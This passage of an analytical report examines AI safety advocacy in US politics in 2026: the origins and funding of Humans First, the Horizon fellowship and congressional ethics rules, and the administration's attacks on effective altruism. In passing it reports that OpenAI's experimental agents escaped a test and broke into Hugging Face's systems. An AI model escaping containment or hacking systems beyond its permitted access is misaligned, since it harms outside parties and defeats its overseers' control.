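Both parts of Kremer's reply could be literally true, but they omit a good deal. Humans First may have been a separate legal entity when she arrived, but CAIS staff had created it and looked for someone to fill her role. No record shows a direct gift from Moskovitz. His grantmaker's funding of CAIS may have made it easier for CAIS to lend to others, though nobody has traced the loan to a particular grant. Transformer, which gives the fullest account, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

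The charge of astroturfing is therefore largely right about how Humans First began. It fits the group less well after April, by which time Kremer had replaced most of the original leaders with Trump campaigners. The group's platform, which includes visa restrictions, also looks more like their work than that of a San Francisco research nonprofit. But outsiders can't tell how independent the group is as long as Kremer won't say how much it owes CAIS.

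The relaunch did not satisfy the critics. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, argued that the group was still left-wing because it used Action Network, a platform for progressive organizing, and because its leaders included Ornstein and McCoy. Berrien is right about Action Network but relied on NBC's report from March, before the relaunch. The article treats the group's nonpartisan description of itself as a retreat from "America First," although the nonpartisan description came first.

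### Brendan Steinhauser and the Alliance for Secure AI

Brendan Steinhauser, who recommended Kremer, had already moved from conservative campaigning to AI. He directed federal and state campaigns for FreedomWorks, a group that helped build the Tea Party, and was the lead organizer of its large march on Washington in September 2009. He later managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 re-election campaign in Texas. He also ran campaigns for other members of Congress, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*.

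In 2025 Steinhauser launched the Alliance for Secure AI, a 501(c)(3) of which he is chief executive. That year it opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws and, in December, Trump's executive order on the same subject. It has also criticized Meta and OpenAI over harm to children. Its website JobLoss.ai counts jobs that employers have cut while citing AI as a factor. The total had reached 127,000 by April 2026.

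Unlike Kremer, Steinhauser has run campaigns for sitting members of Congress as well as protests against them. He also works easily with Democrats. In August 2026 he and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a letter asking Trump to investigate OpenAI after one of its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to ARI's *In the News*. The two men kept their organizations separate and cooperated on a single request, which seems to be easier than putting left and right into one organization, as Humans First had tried to do.

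Steinhauser has also sat on the board of the AI Policy Institute, whose founder once helped start effective altruism groups at colleges, though this doesn't tie Steinhauser himself to EA. His roles show how few people serve as links between conservative politics and AI safety, since he advised a polling institute, ran a campaign group and helped CAIS find a leader for another.

### What organizers can do that lobbyists can't

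Congressional offices used to ask CAIP whom it represented, and its lobbyists had no good answer. Organizers can answer that question, because a volunteer from PauseAI US can speak as a voter and Kremer can tell a Republican that she speaks for people who supported Trump before he was president. She was still meeting lawmakers herself in late July, but she could cite the protests as evidence of support.

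Organizers can also work at the local level, where federal lobbyists don't. Data center developers need approval from towns and counties, where a few dozen determined residents may be enough to delay a project. According to the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Volcovici and Baertlein cite, only 14% of Americans would support a data center for AI in their own community. Humans First gave local groups that were already angry a date and a name, and they signed themselves up.

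This approach means losing control over the message. Kremer told Reuters that she does not support moratoriums on data center approvals and wants an open process that holds developers to their promises, but the protesters Transformer met in New Jersey wanted construction stopped. Neither demand would do much directly about catastrophic risk, and a company can respond to either by building somewhere else.

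McCoy thought everyday worries could still lead people to the larger ones. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that caring about immediate problems doesn't mean people "don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. This is reasonable, since many people hold both concerns, but the data center protests have not yet produced a law on advanced AI. PauseAI US volunteers ask for exactly what the group wants, but far fewer people have joined them than have joined the protests.

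The left has since organized separately. Ornstein now works for Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and unions launched in August 2026. Its aims include preventing AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the group held walkouts in 50 cities and on college campuses in October, but that only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. No public record connects Irreplaceable to the left coalition that split from Humans First.

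Groups evidently find it difficult to avoid leaning toward one party. Humans in Control (2026) describes itself as a cross-partisan movement, but Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists it as a partner in that walkout alongside the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and other mostly progressive organizations.

### Does the origin matter to anyone?

Most supporters of Humans First seem not to care that effective altruists helped start it. Bannon and others signed the May letter two months after Sacks publicized the connection to millions of people. Many of them already distrusted AI companies, so their support doesn't prove that the group could win over skeptical Republicans.

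In New Jersey, most protesters knew nothing about Humans First except its name. Some progressives had written to the local organizer beforehand, worried about the group's ties to the right. The organizer learned only on the day of the protest that Kremer had helped arrange the January 6 rally, and went ahead because she was there to oppose a data center. Kremer's past troubled these people more than the Center for AI Safety's did.

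The connection matters most to a small number of conservatives who want few limits on AI. Transformer found their criticism mainly on X and in private conversations in Washington. Several have a financial or political interest in the outcome. For example, Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future. These conservatives would probably oppose Humans First whoever had founded it, but its origins give them a reason to dismiss Kremer without arguing about AI, and Trump listens to some of them.

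Elmore has less to hide, since her own fundraising appeal mentions her years in effective altruism. Critics can still dismiss her for that history, and her attacks on Anthropic won't persuade someone who distrusts the whole movement. Kremer can at least address the funding problem. She told Transformer in August that Humans First would raise funds to repay the Center for AI Safety over the following months. If it does so and publishes the amount and the names of its other large donors, critics will have to rely on events from before April 2026.

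## The Horizon fellowship and other training programs

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, trains them in how government works, and pays them for up to two years while they work in Congress, at a federal agency or at a think tank. It does not lobby or campaign, but it supplies people to the offices that advocacy groups try to persuade. When a lobbyist from ARI or a volunteer from PauseAI US meets a senator's staff about AI, one of the staff may be a Horizon fellow.

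Congress has few AI specialists of its own. In October 2026, no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office*). Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such staffer. In other offices, technical knowledge comes mostly from committee staff. Independent experts are hard to find outside Congress too. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* points out that many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies with the most at stake.

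### How the fellowship works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the program for 2027. Applicants answer written questions, provide references, do interviews and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience, but the strongest applicants know a technology well from work, research or private study.

From January to March, the new fellows train part time and online in how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers, and nearly all find a place. Once they start, usually in the summer, Horizon pays them and the host directs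 their work.

Horizon's claim to neutrality depends on this arrangement, which partly supports it. Offices interview fellows and can turn them down. But Horizon selects the fellows, and its introductions may affect which offices the fellows consider.

Fellows are paid well by congressional standards. Those with at least three years' experience or a doctorate get a base salary of $130,000, almost exactly the pay level for senior aides in the House's 2024 lobbying rules. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can be placed only at think tanks. A new senior level, for people with about 12 years' experience, pays $190,000 or more. All fellows also get $20,000 in stipends, and congressional offices pay none of these costs.

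Some fellows are very young for such jobs. One, chosen to work on AI policy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Washington and Lee University they were the first person to win the congressional fellowship straight from an undergraduate degree. Others begin outside government. Brian O'Neil, who had just finished a master's degree in biological threats, was due to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

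Horizon says more than 90% of its former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. It has also added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who already have policy or government experience, which places them in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to get started, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Both figures appear in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025.

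Horizon's donors became harder to identify in 2024. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without being named in the filings. Moskovitz and Tuna could have provided most of that $10.9 million or none of it. Smaller gifts came from the Packard Foundation and from Giving What We Can, an effective altruism group that asks people to pledge part of their income. Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that profiles grantmakers.

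Horizon also funds other organizations that pay for fellows in government, so several routes into government that appear separate share a funder. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

### The 2023 investigation

Few people outside Washington had heard of Horizon before October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. At the time, the Senate was holding closed forums with technology executives, and major AI legislation seemed possible.

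Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing advanced AI. Horizon had also placed people with the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Defense Department and RAND.

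Critics told Politico that this network would draw Congress's attention toward speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would cost those companies the most and help smaller competitors, a claim other experts disputed.

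The evidence of the fellows' access was stronger than the evidence of their influence. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows inside a closed Senate forum, and Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would help draft legislation. But Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow had worked on licensing. Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with a biotechnology commission, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. The committee later hired that fellow full time.

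Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

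Both statements could be true, since a person can find a subject interesting without being alarmed by it. But an advertisement like that will mostly attract people who already worry about catastrophe, so the early fellows may have tended to share that worry even if nobody screened them. Horizon's own page no longer had that wording by the time Politico looked.

Levine said that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said it had since become independent. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

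### Senator Banks's chip bill

Two years later, shortly before the wider political attacks on effective altruism in 2026, the conservative Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That supports Horizon's claim to work with both parties, though a group that only wanted influence would do the same.

The article's most specific suggestion was about Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellowship his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Many effective altruists favor keeping such chips from China.

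The Washington Examiner did not show that the fellow had worked on the letters or the bill, or that Horizon or its donors had asked for either. It asked Banks's office, which did not respond. The article also leaves unclear whether the fellow was still there when the office drafted the bill. Banks may have had other reasons to write it, since the article says national security hawks also want chip controls.

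Two fellows' profiles on Horizon's website are better evidence. One described work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other described research on export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them. So Horizon fellows have worked on policies that many effective altruists support, but anyone at that bureau would probably work on export controls, regardless of who paid them.

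The article called Horizon's links to effective altruism deep, but its evidence about staff was mixed. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that received nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. That tie is only through a past employer's funder. A closer link is Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a prominent figure in the movement, who once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

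A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays opposing heavy regulation and apocalyptic arguments about AI. Nobody has surveyed the fellows, so it's hard to tell how typical these critics are.

### The rules in Congress

Both newspapers wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress. This looks wrong for members' offices and committees. The act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, lets the head of a federal agency borrow an employee from certain nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension.

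The act's definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, so the act is a plausible basis for a placement at the Commerce or State Department. The definition also covers the military, the courts and several legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but it does not mention the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with those already listed.

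Congressional fellowships depend on exceptions to each chamber's ban on private support for official work. The House adopted its ban in 1977, after a commission asked whether private individuals or companies should pay for the chamber's business and concluded that they should not. It made an exception for educational programs. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) and the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* set out the current conditions:

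| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the program | Mainly to educate the fellow, without giving special interests an undue advantage | Mainly to educate the fellow |
| Work the fellow may not do | Anything that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor | Issues related to the interests of a company, person or industry that provides most of the funding |
| Public record of who pays | None that the manual requires | The supervising senator reports the source and amount at the start, every quarter and at the end |

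The Senate committee's guidance also states its restriction more broadly, barring fellows from working on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds the program. Fellows whose pay meets a threshold, which was $150,160 in 2025, must also file a personal financial disclosure. This requirement would cover Horizon's new senior fellows but probably not the others.

The House rules are harder to apply to Horizon. They define a fellow as someone in a mid-career program who still draws pay from an employer. A new graduate doesn't fit that definition well, although an outside organization may also pay an intern. The House Ethics Committee concedes that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ. The committee recommends asking fellows to agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House, and bars them from carrying business cards that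 suggest they work for the House.

### Whose interest counts?

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. He called Horizon's arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress. The Washington Examiner used the same quotation two years later.

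"Industry" is a poor description of Open Philanthropy, though Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. The case against Horizon is therefore fairly weak if only financial interests count.

The case is stronger if a donor's policy goals count. Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee that paying for fellows in order to promote a policy view or build relationships for later advocacy harms Congress. He answered the objection that experts who can't work on their own subject aren't much use by arguing that the programs exist to educate fellows, not to give congressional offices free labor.

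The congressional rules are roughly the same, but Horizon describes fellows in its notice as giving government understanding it lacks. Other science fellowships do this too, and it's clearly what the host offices want. If Congress strictly enforced Stretton's reading, AI specialists whose sponsors cared about AI would have to work on something else.

The rules don't settle whether the relevant interest is Horizon's or its donors'. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum, and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization." An AI bill would not obviously benefit such an organization. It might well advance the goals of Good Ventures, but Good Ventures doesn't employ the fellows.

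Senate disclosure forms don't reliably show who ultimately funds a fellow. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* describes fellows who correctly named their program as their funder, on forms that didn't list the program's own sponsors, including Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A form that names Horizon would likewise leave out Good Ventures. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be full disclosure of where such fellows come from.

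Many fellows or their supervisors don't file the forms. POGO compared AAAS's directory with Senate records and found that only 42% of the fellows placed in the Senate between 2008 and 2018 had submitted even one of the two required forms. About 14% of the reports filed from 2016 to 2018 omitted who was paying. These findings predate Horizon, and busy offices may be as much to blame for the poor filing as sponsors.

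Horizon's point about host offices is a good response to the suspicion that donors give fellows orders, which no published evidence supports. It is less convincing about subtler influence, because even a closely supervised fellow helps choose which experts to call and what goes into a memo. The host can correct for a fellow's outlook only if someone senior knows enough to notice it.

POGO once ran its own congressional fellowship, with much stricter separation from its fellows. It published each fellow's stipend, had fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and spoke to them only about employment matters. Horizon could easily publish stipends too, but limiting contact would be harder because its community of more than 100 fellows and alumni is part of what it offers.

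### Older science fellowships

AAAS, a scientific society, has sent scientists to work in government since 1973. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that five AI companies were helping to pay for a new group of AAAS fellows. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had suggested the idea to AAAS's chief executive over dinner that July. By October, six fellows were working in the Senate. Heinrich and Rounds took one each, though both already had a Horizon fellow.

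| Program | Started | Known funding | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS science and technology fellowships | 1973 | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | More than 270 fellows in 2023 |
| AAAS rapid response AI fellows | 2023 | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | 6 fellows in 2023 |
| TechCongress | 2015 | First LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, later philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations | Nearly 100 fellows by late 2023 |
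| Horizon | 2022 | First Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures; in 2024 mostly donor-advised funds | More than 100 fellows and alumni by 2026 |

The companies had a more direct financial stake in AI legislation than Moskovitz did. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Horizon and Open Philanthropy say something similar about themselves. Anyone who accepts or rejects that assurance for Microsoft should probably do the same for Open Philanthropy.

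Donors' interests are less of a problem for AAAS's main program because it covers so many sciences that no donor cares about most of the fellows' work. TechCongress gets a similar result by choosing generalists. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he regards an applicant who only wants to work on AI as a "red flag". Horizon looks for expertise in AI and biotechnology, the two subjects that most interested its first funder.

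Older programs have had worse conflicts of interest. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow at the Senate energy committee. The fellow wrote on the society's blog about working on an energy bill, and the society endorsed the bill after the Senate added a nuclear amendment. POGO could not establish which sections of the bill the fellow worked on, but the sponsor's interest was much more concrete than in the Banks case.

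Even supporters of these programs see them as a stopgap. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped Congress would one day have enough permanent experts not to need them. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, complained that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. About two thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay, but fewer than a third can. Moran's planned AI position would avoid the conflict over funding because the fellow would join his own staff. However, a fixed-term fellow could still leave just after learning the job.

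### GovAI, MATS and where fellows go next

Other programs train people without placing them in government. GovAI, a research organization with American and British branches, ran a summer fellowship in Washington from June to August 2026. Each fellow completed an AI governance research project under an expert supervisor and met others in the field, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). The fellows came from several professions and academic disciplines, and some were new to their subject.

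MATS, a research program based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. It mostly produces technical researchers, but ARI has employed people with MATS backgrounds. Neither program teaches people how to get a bill through a committee. A group that hires from them gets someone who can explain the technology or analyze a proposal, but still needs somebody like Waldrip or Calidas to persuade legislators to support it.

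Horizon's alumni would suit an advocacy group better, since they know both AI and how a government office works. No published count was found of former Horizon, GovAI or MATS fellows at advocacy groups. Horizon's figure of more than 90% combines policy and government jobs, and "policy" could mean a think tank, a company or a lobbying group. The jobs it highlights are at the State Department, the Pentagon and a national commission on biotechnology.

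Congressional fellowships can lead to advocacy work, as they did for Calidas at ARI and Calvin at Encode. But two examples aren't enough to tell how common this is, particularly among Horizon's alumni.

Horizon also offered grants of up to $50,000 in 2025 to people starting policy careers, but it would not fund work at 501(c)(4) organizations or other lobbying or campaigning, according to a notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The restriction doesn't stop recipients from becoming lobbyists later. Stretton wanted Congress to bar former fellows from lobbying their old offices for a year.

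Fellows may also affect advocacy groups without joining them. Green-Lowe suspected this had happened when funders rejected CAIP, but he did not name the fellows or their programs, so his suspicion isn't evidence against Horizon. Still, a fellow who has met a group's lobbyists is an obvious person for a grantmaker to ask about the group.

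## The 2026 campaign against effective altruism, and whether the charge of insularity holds

Reporters and ethics watchdogs had questioned the Horizon fellowship's ties to effective altruism since 2023. In September 2026 the Trump administration broadened the complaint to the whole movement, which officials blamed for the push to regulate AI. Their attacks rest on the charge that AI safety groups are insular, with staff, funders and advisers who come from one small circle and share its blind spots and interests.

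### What officials said

The campaign followed a summer of alarming news about AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, called for slower development.

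President Trump rejected the warnings, telling Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia on September 14 that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X the same week. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, argued that organizations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could make the United States less competitive.

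On September 16 an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist. The caption, which Mathur (2026) quotes in *P(doom)*, said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country."

Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's best-known attack on the movement alongside the September remarks, but Hegseth made it earlier, in February, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. In the full post, which a forum user copied into *Department of War*, he demanded access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military to submit. He also directed the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would stop military contractors from doing business with it, according to Common Dreams. Some effective altruists enjoyed the attention, and one commenter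 on *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) wrote that Hegseth's line "made my heart leap with joy!"

In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) traces the conflict to the department's September post and describes the post as seemingly unprompted. The February dispute suggests that the conflict began earlier, in a quarrel with one supplier.

Later in September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among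 the people who had built the network.

### Why the people became the target

The administration opposed rules that would slow American AI companies. Officials argued that such rules would let China get ahead, and Forlini adds that they feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

Warnings about AI had become harder to dismiss because the heads of leading AI companies were making them and members of both parties were writing bills. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit the wider concern before it led to legislation. The movement was a convenient target because some of its members hold views that most conservatives dislike, such as support for open borders. Amodei was a convenient target for similar reasons. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a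 little too weird" for the president.

*The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) makes a more serious argument. It describes effective altruism as a set of "overlapping institutions and fortunes" trying to control the future of AI, and compares its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. The comparison is overblown, but it is fair to ask who gets to decide how AI develops. That question also applies to the companies and officials who want fewer rules.

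Most legislators can't check technical claims themselves, so they also have a practical reason to care where advocates come from. If ten groups with the same funder repeat one view, a busy aide may mistake it for ten independent opinions.

The charge of insularity combines four claims: the staff share one background, the donors are few, the groups coordinate, and shared assumptions narrow what the groups ask for. Some of these can be true without the others.

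### Do the staff share one background?

Forlini cites a 2024 survey published on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 70% of the effective altruists surveyed leaned left, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32.4. Most effective altruists do not lobby anyone, however, and no comparable survey of advocacy staff appears to exist.

The groups' own staff lists show a wider range of backgrounds than the charge of insularity suggests. People from Congress outnumber former AI safety researchers at ARI, the Frontier Security Institute's leaders came mostly from government, and Humans First has Trump campaigners, who don't fit the description of young left-leaning philosophers.

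Most of the people documented as having taken part in the movement, such as Gastfriend, Green-Lowe and Elmore, founded or led groups. The claim therefore fits founders much better than the lobbyists they hired.

That count could be too low. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Some of them may work for advocacy groups whose staff pages don't mention the movement.

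The critics also disagree about what background AI safety advocates share. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that some AI safety experts came from the effort to police disinformation on social media. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who suggested ways to restrict Trump's Facebook posts in 2021 and later advised an OpenAI grant program on public participation in AI rules. That career has no obvious connection to effective altruism, and he doesn't appear on the staff lists of the groups described here.

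### How few are the donors?

The largest dollar figure in the campaign came from a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. According to the New York Post's summary of the report, quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a tight network of donors centered on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more.

Much of the $5.9 billion probably had nothing to do with AI. The Bull Moose Project seems to have counted all of Coefficient Giving's grants, which include money for global health. The Post also gave a narrower figure of $611 million for candidates, politically active nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, and AI safety organizations. That is about a tenth of the larger total, and it still combines election money with research.

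The Post added that 99.8% of the candidates who received donations were Democrats. A count of donations to candidates would not include independent advertising, such as Public First Action's ads for Republican Marsha Blackburn.

The Bull Moose Project, which published the report, shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. The Post asked Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, for comment but did not tell readers who funds his group.

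The claim that AI safety advocacy has few large donors is nevertheless mostly right. Most of the groups described here have depended on Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn or both, and CAIP closed after a handful of funders turned it down.

Critics on the left make this complaint too. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that AI safety money mainly supports a self-selecting community of researchers and activists, through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. He reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, while global health and development got about $150 million.

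Davis also argues that AI safety can't be a neglected problem when Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion. But investors value Anthropic for the AI it sells, and that figure doesn't measure how much money is available to make AI safe or to lobby for rules. Davis's argument about the grants is stronger.

The number of donors will probably rise soon. In August, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimated that shares pledged to philanthropy could be worth well over $100 billion once OpenAI and Anthropic went public. Anthropic went public on November 19. Shultz writes in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026) that the listing made many employees with effective altruist leanings millionaires and billionaires. Their gifts could make advocacy groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn, but more of the money would then come from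 people who got rich at the companies the groups want regulated.

### Do the groups coordinate?

AI safety groups do coordinate, and much of their coordination is public. On September 16, ARI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and the CAIS Action Fund joined many other organizations in asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards, independent audits of AI models and protection for stronger state laws. The coalition was much wider than the effective altruism movement. Its other signatories included the Institute for Family Studies, Consumer Reports and Common Cause, the last two of which are decades older than the movement.

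The more serious accusation is that the groups coordinate in secret. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel 2026) argues that Coxon belonged to an effective altruist network before joining OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the network helped turn his resignation into a media event. Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which also suggests he meant what he said. Help with publicity is normal in politics and doesn't make a warning false, though reporters should have mentioned any earlier ties.

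Opponents of AI regulation also coordinate, and some disclose less. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced at least two dozen AI campaigns that Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, appears to have run on X. More than 80 influencers promoted articles that mostly favored the AI industry, and some articles attacked "AI doomers." Most posts did not mention payment.

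Several of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, who is senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. Sacks had shared Schachtel's essay against Humans First. Model Republic also has an interest in the subject, because it shares social media accounts with the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticizes AI companies.

### The Stanford Review's chain

The most detailed accusation of coordination came from a student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) describes "a premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government slowdown of AI. Wang begins with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 open letter in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow the development of automated AI research.

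The letter credited two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, with organizational support. Wang then looked for links between the nonprofits and effective altruism, including in the careers and donations of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

| Link | Kind of EA tie | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley has had an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015 and spoke at a movement conference in 2016 | Participation | He took part in the movement about ten years before the letter |
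| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 | Past employer | He recently worked for an organization that advises donors on AI risk and similar causes |
| Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | Past employer's funder | Nothing about Hedley, since FTX collapsed in 2022 |
| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Employer's funder | He has a current role at an organization that depends on Coefficient Giving |
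| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | Past employer, if its founder is an effective altruist | Very little, because Wang calls the founder one without linking to any evidence |
| Adler gave money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Anthropic indirectly helps fund | None | He and Anthropic support the same political committee |
| Encode receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funder | One of Encode's donors gives heavily to work on AI risk |

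Hedley's links are substantial, since he took part in the movement and worked for organizations close to it. Adler's links are weak. His donation to the committee gives no reason to think that Anthropic or effective altruists were paying him. Encode had already disclosed its link on its website.

None of this proves that the effort was premeditated. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Getting 1,300 signatures in a week suggests that the organizers had prepared beforehand, that many employees were already worried, or both. Wang's chain connects the letter's helpers to effective altruism, but not its signatories. The signatories' reasons for asking the government to slow down their own employers matter more than Hedley's old forum account.

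Wang also points out that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills on July 23, had accepted donations from Anthropic. Companies can't legally give directly to federal candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a company political committee. The letter came out five days after the bills were introduced, so it can't have prompted them.

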